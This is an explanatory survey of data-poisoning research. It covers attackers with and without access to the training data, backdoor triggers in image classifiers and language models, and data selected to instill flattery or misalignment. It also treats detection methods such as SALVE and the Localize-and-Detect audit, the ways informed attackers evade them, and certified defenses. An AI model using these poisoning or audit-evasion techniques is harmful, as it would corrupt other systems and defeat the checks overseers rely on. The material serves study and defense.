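Deng and colleagues also tested attackers who see part of the data. They generated 300 rows with 500,000 features each and showed the attacker a random share of the rows, from 0 to 100 percent in 5-point steps. The attacker targeted the feature that looked weakest in those rows, and they counted how many poison rows it took to get that feature selected. The oblivious attacker, who saw none of the data, needed many more poison rows than the attacker who saw all of it, and attackers who saw part of it fell in between.

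Results on two medical datasets were similar to those on the random numbers. One dataset held 19,993 gene measurements for each of 187 smokers, some with lung cancer, and the other held 5,748 for each of 171 patients. Even after seeing half the rows, the attacker could not identify the weakest gene. On the MNIST digits, where each pixel is a feature, the number of poison rows fell faster as the attacker saw more data. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to the much greater noise in the gene data.

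The example with 1,000 features shows why noise hides the weak feature. A score of 33 adds up small coincidences across all the rows, so half of the rows would give only about 16.5 on average. Scores from half of the rows have a standard deviation of about 7, so about 20 of the 1,000 features would look at least that weak by chance. With a fifth of the rows, about 140 would. In cleaner data, a pixel has much the same relation to the label in any large part of the dataset, so scores from part of the data are a better guide to scores from all of it.

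A second theorem in the same work covers a learner that classifies points in a plane by separating them with a line through the origin. If the attacker adds a share ε of poisoned examples, the extra error is proportional to ε when the attacker sees the training data and at most proportional to ε² when it doesn't. Cutting ε from 10 to 1 percent would therefore divide the extra error by 10 for the data-aware attacker and by about 100 for the oblivious one. The oblivious attacker also doesn't know the direction of the true line, which the data-aware attacker can work out from the examples. An attacker who knew the direction could probably do almost as much damage without seeing any of the data, so the gap seems to come from not knowing the distribution rather than from not seeing the sample.

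Seeing the data matters more for deletion. If an attacker has to choose rows by position without seeing them, the learner is left with a smaller random sample. An attacker who can see the data can delete the rows closest to the true line, which removes the examples that show the learner where the line runs. The same is true of most reweighting attacks, because genuine examples do harm only if the attacker knows which ones to favor.

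### Canceling the advantage with more data

A learner can often cancel the advantage of an attacker who sees the data by collecting a large sample and training on a small random part of it. Blanc and Valiant (2024) prove this for a very wide range of tasks and attacks in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*. The attacker may see the whole sample, but does not know which part the learner will use. In the Lasso example, the feature that is weakest in the whole sample would probably not be weakest in that part. Blanc and Valiant conclude that "private data does not afford much more robustness than public data".

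In the general bound, the collection needed for the guarantee grows with the fourth power of the number of examples the learner trains on, so a learner that trains on 1,000 examples might have to collect about a trillion. A much smaller collection may be enough in practice, but for some tasks the learner has to collect more examples than it trains on.

How much an attacker gains from seeing the training data depends on the task. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) compares two problems about a bell-shaped cloud of points in many dimensions. If the learner has to estimate the center of the cloud, seeing the data gives the attacker no real advantage. If the learner only has to decide whether the center is at the origin, it can need considerably more examples against an attacker who has seen the data than against one who hasn't, though this gap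 seems to disappear for tests that run in a reasonable time.

Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, construct a task that a learner can solve when an oblivious attacker adds examples, but cannot solve with any amount of data when the attacker is data-aware. They call the task somewhat contrived. Their result is consistent with that of Blanc and Valiant, whose bound grows with the number of different examples that could occur, because that number is infinite in this task.

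### Is a secret training set like a key?

Researchers disagree about whether a defender should rely on the attacker not knowing the data. Wang and Chaudhuri assume a fully informed attacker, arguing that security by obscurity is bad practice and that attackers can often reverse-engineer a system's parameters.

Deng and colleagues argue that keeping the training data secret is not obscurity in this sense. Their oblivious attacker knows every detail of the algorithm and the distribution, and lacks only the randomly drawn examples. Someone attacking a well-designed cipher likewise knows how it works but not the key. They give the realistic example of organizations that train a model together through a cryptographic protocol, so that each sees only its own data. Canonne and colleagues more cautiously call secrecy a "potential (partial) defense".

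Comparing the training data to a key fits the Lasso game, where the referee draws the data at random and the attacker gets one attempt. Outside the game, a key protects a system only if outsiders have not seen it and the owner can replace it after a leak, but training data often meet neither condition.

Developers of language models take much of their training text from the public web, where attackers can read it and, as Souly and colleagues point out, easily manipulate it. But an attacker still doesn't know exactly which pages a developer will keep. The experiments with partly informed attackers suggest that this uncertainty protects the developer a good deal when the attack depends on noise, and less when any large part of the data resembles the rest.

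An attacker who can't see the training data can gradually learn about it if the owner keeps retraining on the same data. Suppose the attacker tries one feature each time the owner retrains a Lasso model, then checks whether the published model includes it. If one of 1,000 features is weak and the genuine data stay the same, the attacker finds it after about 500 rounds on average. If the owner collects fresh data for every round, a failed attempt doesn't rule out that feature in later rounds, and the average rises to 1,000. Some attackers see more than the finished model. Deng and colleagues note that in federated learning, where participants train a shared model without pooling their data, an attacker sees how the model changes in every round.

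Wang and Chaudhuri's assumption is safer for public data and for models often retrained on the same examples. Deng and colleagues have a good argument when the data are private and new.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* considers an attacker who sees the training set and wants to change one prediction. When no available model fits the data perfectly, a learner has to make random choices to withstand this attacker, but it doesn't have to keep those choices secret. For any learner that hides its random choices, there is another whose guarantee is just as good even if the attacker knows its choices in advance.

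### From Lasso to neural networks

An attacker who cannot see the training set can often use another sample from the same distribution. This works when the attack depends on averages. For example, the reachability condition of Lu and colleagues uses the average gradient over the genuine data, which a separate sample can estimate well. A separate sample is not enough when the attack depends on coincidences in one particular dataset, as it does with Lasso. Whether it is enough against neural networks therefore depends on how far their weak points are coincidences of this kind.

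The easily changed predictions that Xu and colleagues could identify from clean training runs are something like weak features in neural networks. Another of their measures needs only the finished weights of a clean model. If an image is vulnerable mainly because it is ambiguous, an attacker could probably find it with a surrogate model trained on similar data. But all the clean runs used the same training set, so they don't measure how much the vulnerability would change with a different sample of training data.

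Backdoor attacks seem to depend least on seeing the training data. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tested. They built each document from the opening of a public text, a trigger and random gibberish, without tailoring it to the rest of the training set.

Clean-label backdoors in image classifiers are a harder case, because the attacker can't attach a false label to the trigger. Earlier methods used training images from every class. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) requires examples of only the class that the victim should assign to any image with the trigger, plus public images from a different source, which the attacker uses to train a surrogate model. Earlier triggers were arbitrary patterns that the victim had to learn to associate with the class. The Narcissus trigger is a pattern that the surrogate already treats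 as typical of the class, so the attack needs fewer poisoned examples.

On Tiny-ImageNet, Narcissus changed 0.05 percent of the training images and made the victim assign 86 percent of test images with the trigger to the attacker's class. Earlier clean-label attacks with the same budget reached less than 2 percent, even with the full training set. *SAGE* (2026), which evaluates a method for cleaning poisoned data, still lists Narcissus as an attack that needs no knowledge of the victim's training set. Zeng and colleagues compared different methods rather than testing one method with and without the data, so a data-aware version of Narcissus might do better still. But in their tests, a better trigger helped the attacker far more than seeing the full training set.

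## Does knowledge make an attack harder to detect?

Whether a defender notices an attack depends partly on what they inspect: individual training examples, the training set as a whole, the finished model, or the records of where the data came from and how it was sampled.

| What the defender inspects | What can give an attack away | What can escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Single examples | A false label, an impossible value, harmful text | Genuine examples that someone selected or reordered |
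| The distribution of the data | Too many examples of one kind, or a group that stands apart | A small shift in a feature that nobody compares |
| The trained model | Strange outputs, or large differences from an earlier version | Behavior on inputs that nobody tries |
| Records of origin and sampling | An unknown supplier, or a sample that doesn't match the logged procedure | Bad data from a trusted supplier |

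All of these checks can raise false alarms. A stricter check catches more attacks but also rejects more genuine data or clean models, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

### Fewer examples or less conspicuous ones

An attacker who knows the learner can sometimes stay hidden more easily because they have to change less. For example, some predictions are much easier to change than others, so an attacker who can find an easy one needs fewer poisoned examples. An informed attacker may also be able to use ordinary examples, such as genuine images whose gradients resemble those of poisoned ones.

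However, the examples that move a learner fastest are often the most conspicuous. The false label of 10 that took a gradient learner to its target in one step would stand out if similar inputs had genuine labels near 0. Suppose the defender discards every label above a cap c, and the attacker repeats the example (1, c) instead. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting slope of 0, the slope after n copies is

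c(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The attacker wants a slope of at least 1. This takes one copy if the cap is 10, seven if it is 2, and 23 if it is 1.1. If the cap is 1 or lower, no number of copies is enough. Genuine examples would make low caps even harder for the attacker, because they would pull the slope back between the attacker's steps.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) observes that avoiding detection weakens each poisoned example, so the attacker needs more of them. One exception is the malware experiment described earlier, where the smallest alterations did the most damage.

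Using only a few examples is also risky for the attacker, because each one must then have a large effect. The detector in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) uses this by estimating how much every training example contributed to each prediction that the defender cares about. Most predictions depend on many weak influences and very few strong ones, so the detector flags a prediction if unusually many examples influenced it strongly. The defender then removes only the exceptionally influential examples behind the flagged predictions.

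Earlier estimates of influence often missed poisoned examples. A common estimate takes the inner product of the training example's gradient and the test input's gradient, and sums these products over training. Once the learner fits a poisoned example well, the example's gradient becomes short, so the example appears unimportant. Suppose the test gradient has length 1, a poisoned example has a gradient of length 0.01 in the same direction, and a genuine example has a gradient of length 1 with a cosine of 0.05. Their inner products with the test gradient are 0.01 and 0.05, so the genuine example ranks higher. Hammoudeh and Lowd divide each gradient by its length, which changes the scores to 1 and 0.05 and ranks the poisoned example higher.

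Their method often found every malicious example without flagging any clean ones. It also worked against an attacker who optimized the poison to evade it. The attackers in these tests could know the clean data and training settings, but not the random seed.

Knowing the detector helps an attacker in a different way from knowing the learner, by preventing wasted effort. In the example with capped labels, an attacker who knows that the cap is 2 can use labels of 1.99, while one who guesses 3 loses every poisoned example. But the informed attacker still needs about seven copies instead of one, because the labels have to stay within the cap.

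Checks that read examples one at a time have a more basic weakness, since they can miss harm that comes from the examples' combined effect. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Genuine examples in the wrong proportions

A reweighting attack passes any check on single examples because every example is genuine. Suppose a publisher has a pool of 10,000 values, half −1 and half +1, and claims to release a random sample of 1,000. If the publisher deliberately picks 550 +1s and 450 −1s, a learner that computes the mean returns 0.1 instead of the pool's mean of 0.

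A defender who can see the pool has a better test. The number of +1s in an honest draw would have a standard deviation of about 15, so a count of 550 or more would occur about once in 2,000 draws. A more cautious attacker could release only 520 +1s. An honest draw would contain at least that many about one time in ten, but the mean would rise only to 0.04. Here, too, the attacker has to accept a smaller effect to avoid detection.

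The comparison works only if the defender compares the right feature. The preference pairs chosen by logit-linear selection never mention the hidden trait, so counting words or topics might not help. Honest selection also changes the proportions. If a publisher openly keeps only the best-written tenth of a collection, that tenth will differ from the source in many ways, and the defender has to work out which differences matter.

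If the publisher logs the pool, the procedure and the random seed, the defender can also repeat the sampling and check whether the same examples come out. But the publisher must not be able to choose the seed. A publisher who tries 1,000 seeds and keeps the most favorable draw can expect about 549 +1s, almost as many as in the rigged sample, and the log will still match. The seed should come from someone else, or from a public source of randomness after the pool is fixed.

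Attacks that only change the order of the examples don't need to be detected, because the trusted shuffle described earlier undoes them.

### Backdoors and ordinary features

Someone who inspects the entire training set may still be unable to tell whether it contains a backdoor. In the earlier example of the mean learner with a marker, the training set has 100 ordinary values and five marked values of +1. The marker is a backdoor if an attacker wrote the five marked values, but a useful feature if marked items really do have the value +1. The training set is identical in both cases, so a test that uses only the training set must either miss the attack in the first case or raise a false alarm in the second.

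Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the same is true of real data, where a defender cannot tell a backdoor trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the structure of the data or the attack. As an illustration, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The labels stayed correct, and a cat in a hat is a plausible picture. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the classifier more likely to answer "cat".

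Some triggers work even if no attacker interfered with training. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of a fish can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball." Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers. They conclude that every defense against backdoors relies on some assumption, stated or not.

| Assumption behind the defense | When it fails |
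|---|---|
| Poisoned examples form a separate group in the network's internal representation | An attacker who knows about the defense makes them blend in |
| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean inputs | The attacker uses subtle changes and correct labels |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | The model needs features that appear in only a few genuine examples |

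The first row is direct evidence that knowledge of the detector can make an attack harder to detect. The hat attack doesn't need this knowledge because its trigger resembles something that could occur in the data.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a feature when k training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is then

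g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the effect of one more example. For the learner with a marker, a penalty of 100 and many genuine values, g(k) is about k/(k + 100), so the strength at k = 5 is about 0.009.

To measure a feature's strength in a neural network, they put a small red square on 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave those images a false label. They then trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. The more poisoned images a network had trained on, the more strongly it gave the attacker's label to other images with the square, while its output on clean images did not change. A detection algorithm based on this idea removes the examples that contain the strongest feature, and worked against various standard attacks.

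They make this assumption because a natural feature stronger than the attacker's would itself make a better trigger, so a defense would have no basis for singling out the attacker's. A backdoor weak enough to escape detection is therefore less effective than a feature already in the data. But if nobody has tampered with the training set, its strongest feature is natural, and removing the examples that contain it could do harm.

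Records of where data came from can distinguish cases that the data alone cannot. For example, they can distinguish two identical sets of marked values if one came from a trusted instrument and the other from an anonymous account.

### Recovering a hidden trait from the data

A defender can also look for a trait in a dataset without knowing which feature to compare. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* introduces a method called SALVE, which searches for the instruction that would make the original model fit the data best. The reasoning is simplest when a model wrote all the responses under a hidden instruction s*. The expected loss under any other instruction s is

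loss(s) = loss(s*) + KL(s*, s)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the response probabilities under s are from those under s*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the probabilities are the same. So no other instruction can fit the data better on average than the one that produced them.

Suppose the hidden instruction raises the chance that a response ends in the digit 7 from 10 to 20 percent. No single response would look unusual. But a model predicting whether these responses end in 7 has an average loss of 0.545 without the instruction and 0.500 with it, a total difference of about 444 over 10,000 responses. The defender can add up the same small effects that the attacker relies on during training.

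SALVE cannot try every possible sentence, so it starts with a soft prompt, a block of adjustable numbers that takes the place of the instruction's words. It trains these numbers by gradient descent while the model stays fixed. It then has the model put the soft prompt into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the versions that give the lowest training loss.

The researchers tested SALVE on preference data chosen by logit-linear selection. The selector, a small language model with about 1 billion parameters, picked 25,000 of 740,000 pairs to encourage either flattery or misalignment. The researchers ran SALVE three times on each of five models, including the selector. A language model then read each recovered instruction and made five guesses about how training on the data would change a model's behavior. A separate judge decided whether any guess matched the hidden trait, and the researchers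 repeated this ten times per instruction.

On average, at least one guess was right 62 percent of the time for flattery and 74 percent for misalignment. One of the instructions recovered from the flattery data included the words "I love you. I obey you." Results varied widely between runs. On one model, the three flattery scores were 0, 10 and 80 percent, so a defender would need to run the method more than once.

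For randomly chosen pairs, the scores were almost always zero. The highest was 40 percent, for flattery, in a run that recovered no text. Flattery is evidently a common guess even without recovered text, so a moderate score for it is weak evidence. No instruction recovered from random pairs led to a correct guess of misalignment.

SALVE also found signs of harm in training examples that looked harmless to anyone who didn't know the cipher they were written in. The researchers used models that had already learned the cipher. They tested two models with four ciphers, and in each of the eight pairings, at least one of four runs recovered a harmful instruction or a reference to a harmful topic.

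An attacker can't easily defeat SALVE by diluting the data. When the researchers mixed number sequences carrying a hidden animal preference with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to name the animal at about the concentration where training began to affect the student model. But SALVE was much less reliable when the trait came from a direct change to the teacher's internal activity instead of an instruction, naming the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. The researchers tested only datasets they had built to contain hidden effects. A single instruction may also describe only a dataset's most obvious effect, and it can include invented details.

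### Auditing the finished model

A defender who doesn't have the training data can still compare a fine-tuned model with the original. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents an audit for attacks that make a model insert chosen content whenever it performs a certain task. For example, the model might mention Guatemala whenever someone asks for a short poem. The task itself sets off the behavior, so there is no trigger phrase to look for.

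The auditor first gives the original and fine-tuned models prompts from 141 tasks, measures how much their predictions of each next word differ, and shortlists the three tasks with the largest differences. The auditor then samples 90 responses per shortlisted task from each model and searches for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60 percent of the fine-tuned model's responses but in none of the original's.

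The comparison with the original model greatly reduces false alarms. Without it, the second step would have detected 107 of 108 poisoned models, but it would also have flagged 28 of 30 clean ones on at least one task. The shortlist also reduces false alarms. When the auditor ran the second step on all 141 tasks instead of only the shortlisted ones, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

In the main experiment, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 108 copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They called an attack successful if the planted content appeared in at least 60 percent of responses on the target task. The audit identified the right task for 45 of the 53 successful attacks and 11 of the 55 unsuccessful ones. It flagged one of the 30 clean models. In a second family of 108 poisoned models, it identified the right task for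 61.

Seeing inside the models did not help the auditor much. By comparing the models' outputs, the auditor ranked the right task in the top three for 73 of the 108 models, but comparing their internal states achieved this for fewer than 30. Internal states worked every time when the auditor could also compare against clean fine-tuned models, including one trained on the same task, but an auditor would rarely have such models.

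Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew that the audit searches for repeated strings that the original model doesn't produce. This attacker replaced the planted name with several alternatives that had no words in common. In six of the 12 models, the attacker also surrounded them with phrases that the original model often uses. The audit's top finding changed in 11 of the 12 models, but the attack became less successful in all 12. Only two attacks still reached the 60 percent mark, and the audit caught both.

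The researchers caution that this does not show that the audit can withstand an informed attacker, because ten of the attacks were too weak to be a real test, some of them even before the attacker tried to disguise them. The attacker also didn't know the final detection rule, and a name has few natural paraphrases. An attacker whose message can be worded in many ways might be able to disguise it while losing less of the attack's effectiveness.

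An attacker who knew less about the detector had already evaded it once. This attacker knew only that repetition helps the detector, and rotated through five versions of the planted content. The attack still worked on two of the three models trained this way. One of those two escaped detection because its most common string, "1997", appeared in only 42 percent of responses, down from 92 percent in the original attack. The samples are too small to say whether knowing more about the detector helps or hurts the attacker.

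An attacker can also evade the audit by choosing a goal close to what the original model already does. Three successful attacks made the model mention birds in its poems, and the audit missed two of them because the original model already wrote about birds. When the researchers removed the target task from the auditor's list of tasks, the audit passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. An attacker who is flexible about the goal may therefore not have to give up much effect to avoid detection, as in the feature-selection game, where a data-aware attacker could promote whichever feature was weakest.

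### Guarantees that do not depend on detection

A certified defense limits what an attacker can achieve, so the defender doesn't have to notice the attack. A simple version splits the training set into separate groups by a fixed rule, trains a model on each group and lets the models vote. Adding or deleting one example affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. With 250 groups and a vote of 180 to 70, an attacker who knows everything about the data and the learner still can't overturn the prediction with 54 additions or deletions.

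To guarantee anything against b such changes, the defender needs more than b groups. If b is 1 percent of the training set, each group must have fewer than 100 examples, however large the whole set is. If b grows more slowly than the training set, the groups can grow as the set does, and the individual models can become accurate.

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, study an attacker who knows which prediction to change and can replace up to b training examples and reorder the rest. They prove that if b grows more slowly than the training set, any class of rules that can be learned without an attacker can also be learned with one, and the learner can certify its predictions. If b grows in proportion to the training set, this is impossible in general, and the attacker may be able to drive the error rate close to 100 percent.

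The attacker's knowledge still affects which kind of learner works. Gao and colleagues' certified guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the learner's random choices, but the learner may have to use a model, such as a vote, that is more complicated than any rule in the original class. If the attacker doesn't know the random choices, the learner can often stay within the class, but its guarantee then doesn't include certificates for individual predictions.

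Another approach trains each voting model on a random sample of the data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculate guarantees against insertion, deletion and modification. If an attacker modifies ρ of n examples, a random sample of s examples, drawn with replacement, avoids all of them with probability

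(1 − ρ/n)ˢ

If 100 of 13,007 training images are modified and each model is trained on a random sample of 10, a sample has a 92.6 percent chance of containing no modified images. At most 7.4 percent of the votes can then change, so a class that leads by more than about 15 percentage points is certain to win. With 50,000 images and samples of 1,000, the guarantee covers at most 34 modified images, even if the vote is unanimous. Smaller samples give a stronger guarantee, but a model trained on 10 images will usually be less accurate. The defender also has to train many models and can only estimate the vote shares, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, not with certainty.

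Certified defenses can reduce accuracy as well as require a lot of computing power. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite cases in which these defenses caused up to ten times as many errors on clean data. The defenses also protect only against attacks up to a stated size. Logit-linear selection kept 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, so protecting against it would require a guarantee that covers 715,000 deletions.

Sosnin and colleagues give exact certificates for ordinary training, without voting or added noise. They write the attacker's possible changes, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem. A solver then searches for the most damaging attack and tries to prove that no other attack does more damage. Methods that need less computation overestimate what the attacker can do at each step, and on the small datasets tested, they could not guarantee any accuracy above zero.

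The exact method is practical only for very small problems. Sosnin and colleagues used linear models with 80 to 320 training examples and gave the solver one hour per problem. On a set of 100 examples, it could prove which label-flip attack was worst only for up to five flips. Going from five flips to six raises the number of ways to choose the examples from about 75 million to about 1.2 billion. With more flips, the solver still gave a valid upper limit on the damage, but the true worst case might be milder.

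Differentially private training also limits the effect of poisoning. It adds random noise so that changing one training example cannot change the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. Researchers developed it to protect privacy, but *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) shows that it constrains even an attacker who knows the training data, the algorithm and the noise distribution, as long as the noise actually drawn stays secret.

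Suppose a cost that is never negative measures how far the model is from the attacker's goal. After k changes to the training set,

expected cost ≥ e^(−kε) × expected cost without the attack

If ε is 0.1, changing five examples can reduce the attacker's cost by at most 39 percent, and a 90 percent reduction requires changing at least 24. If ε is 1, changing three might be enough for a 90 percent reduction. In experiments, Ma and colleagues found that attacks became effective when they could change enough examples, but reduced the cost by less than the bound allows. The protection may therefore be better than the theory guarantees, or stronger attacks may exist.

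The mean learner shows how much this protection can reduce accuracy. With 100 values between −1 and 1, changing one value moves the mean by at most 0.02. A standard way to make the answer private is to add noise with an average size of 0.02/ε. When ε is 0.1, the average noise is 0.2, about four times the shift that five added values of +1 caused in the unprotected learner. With 10,000 values, the average noise would be only 0.002. But the guarantee would still weaken as more examples were changed, so an attacker who controlled a fixed share of the larger dataset would be much less constrained.
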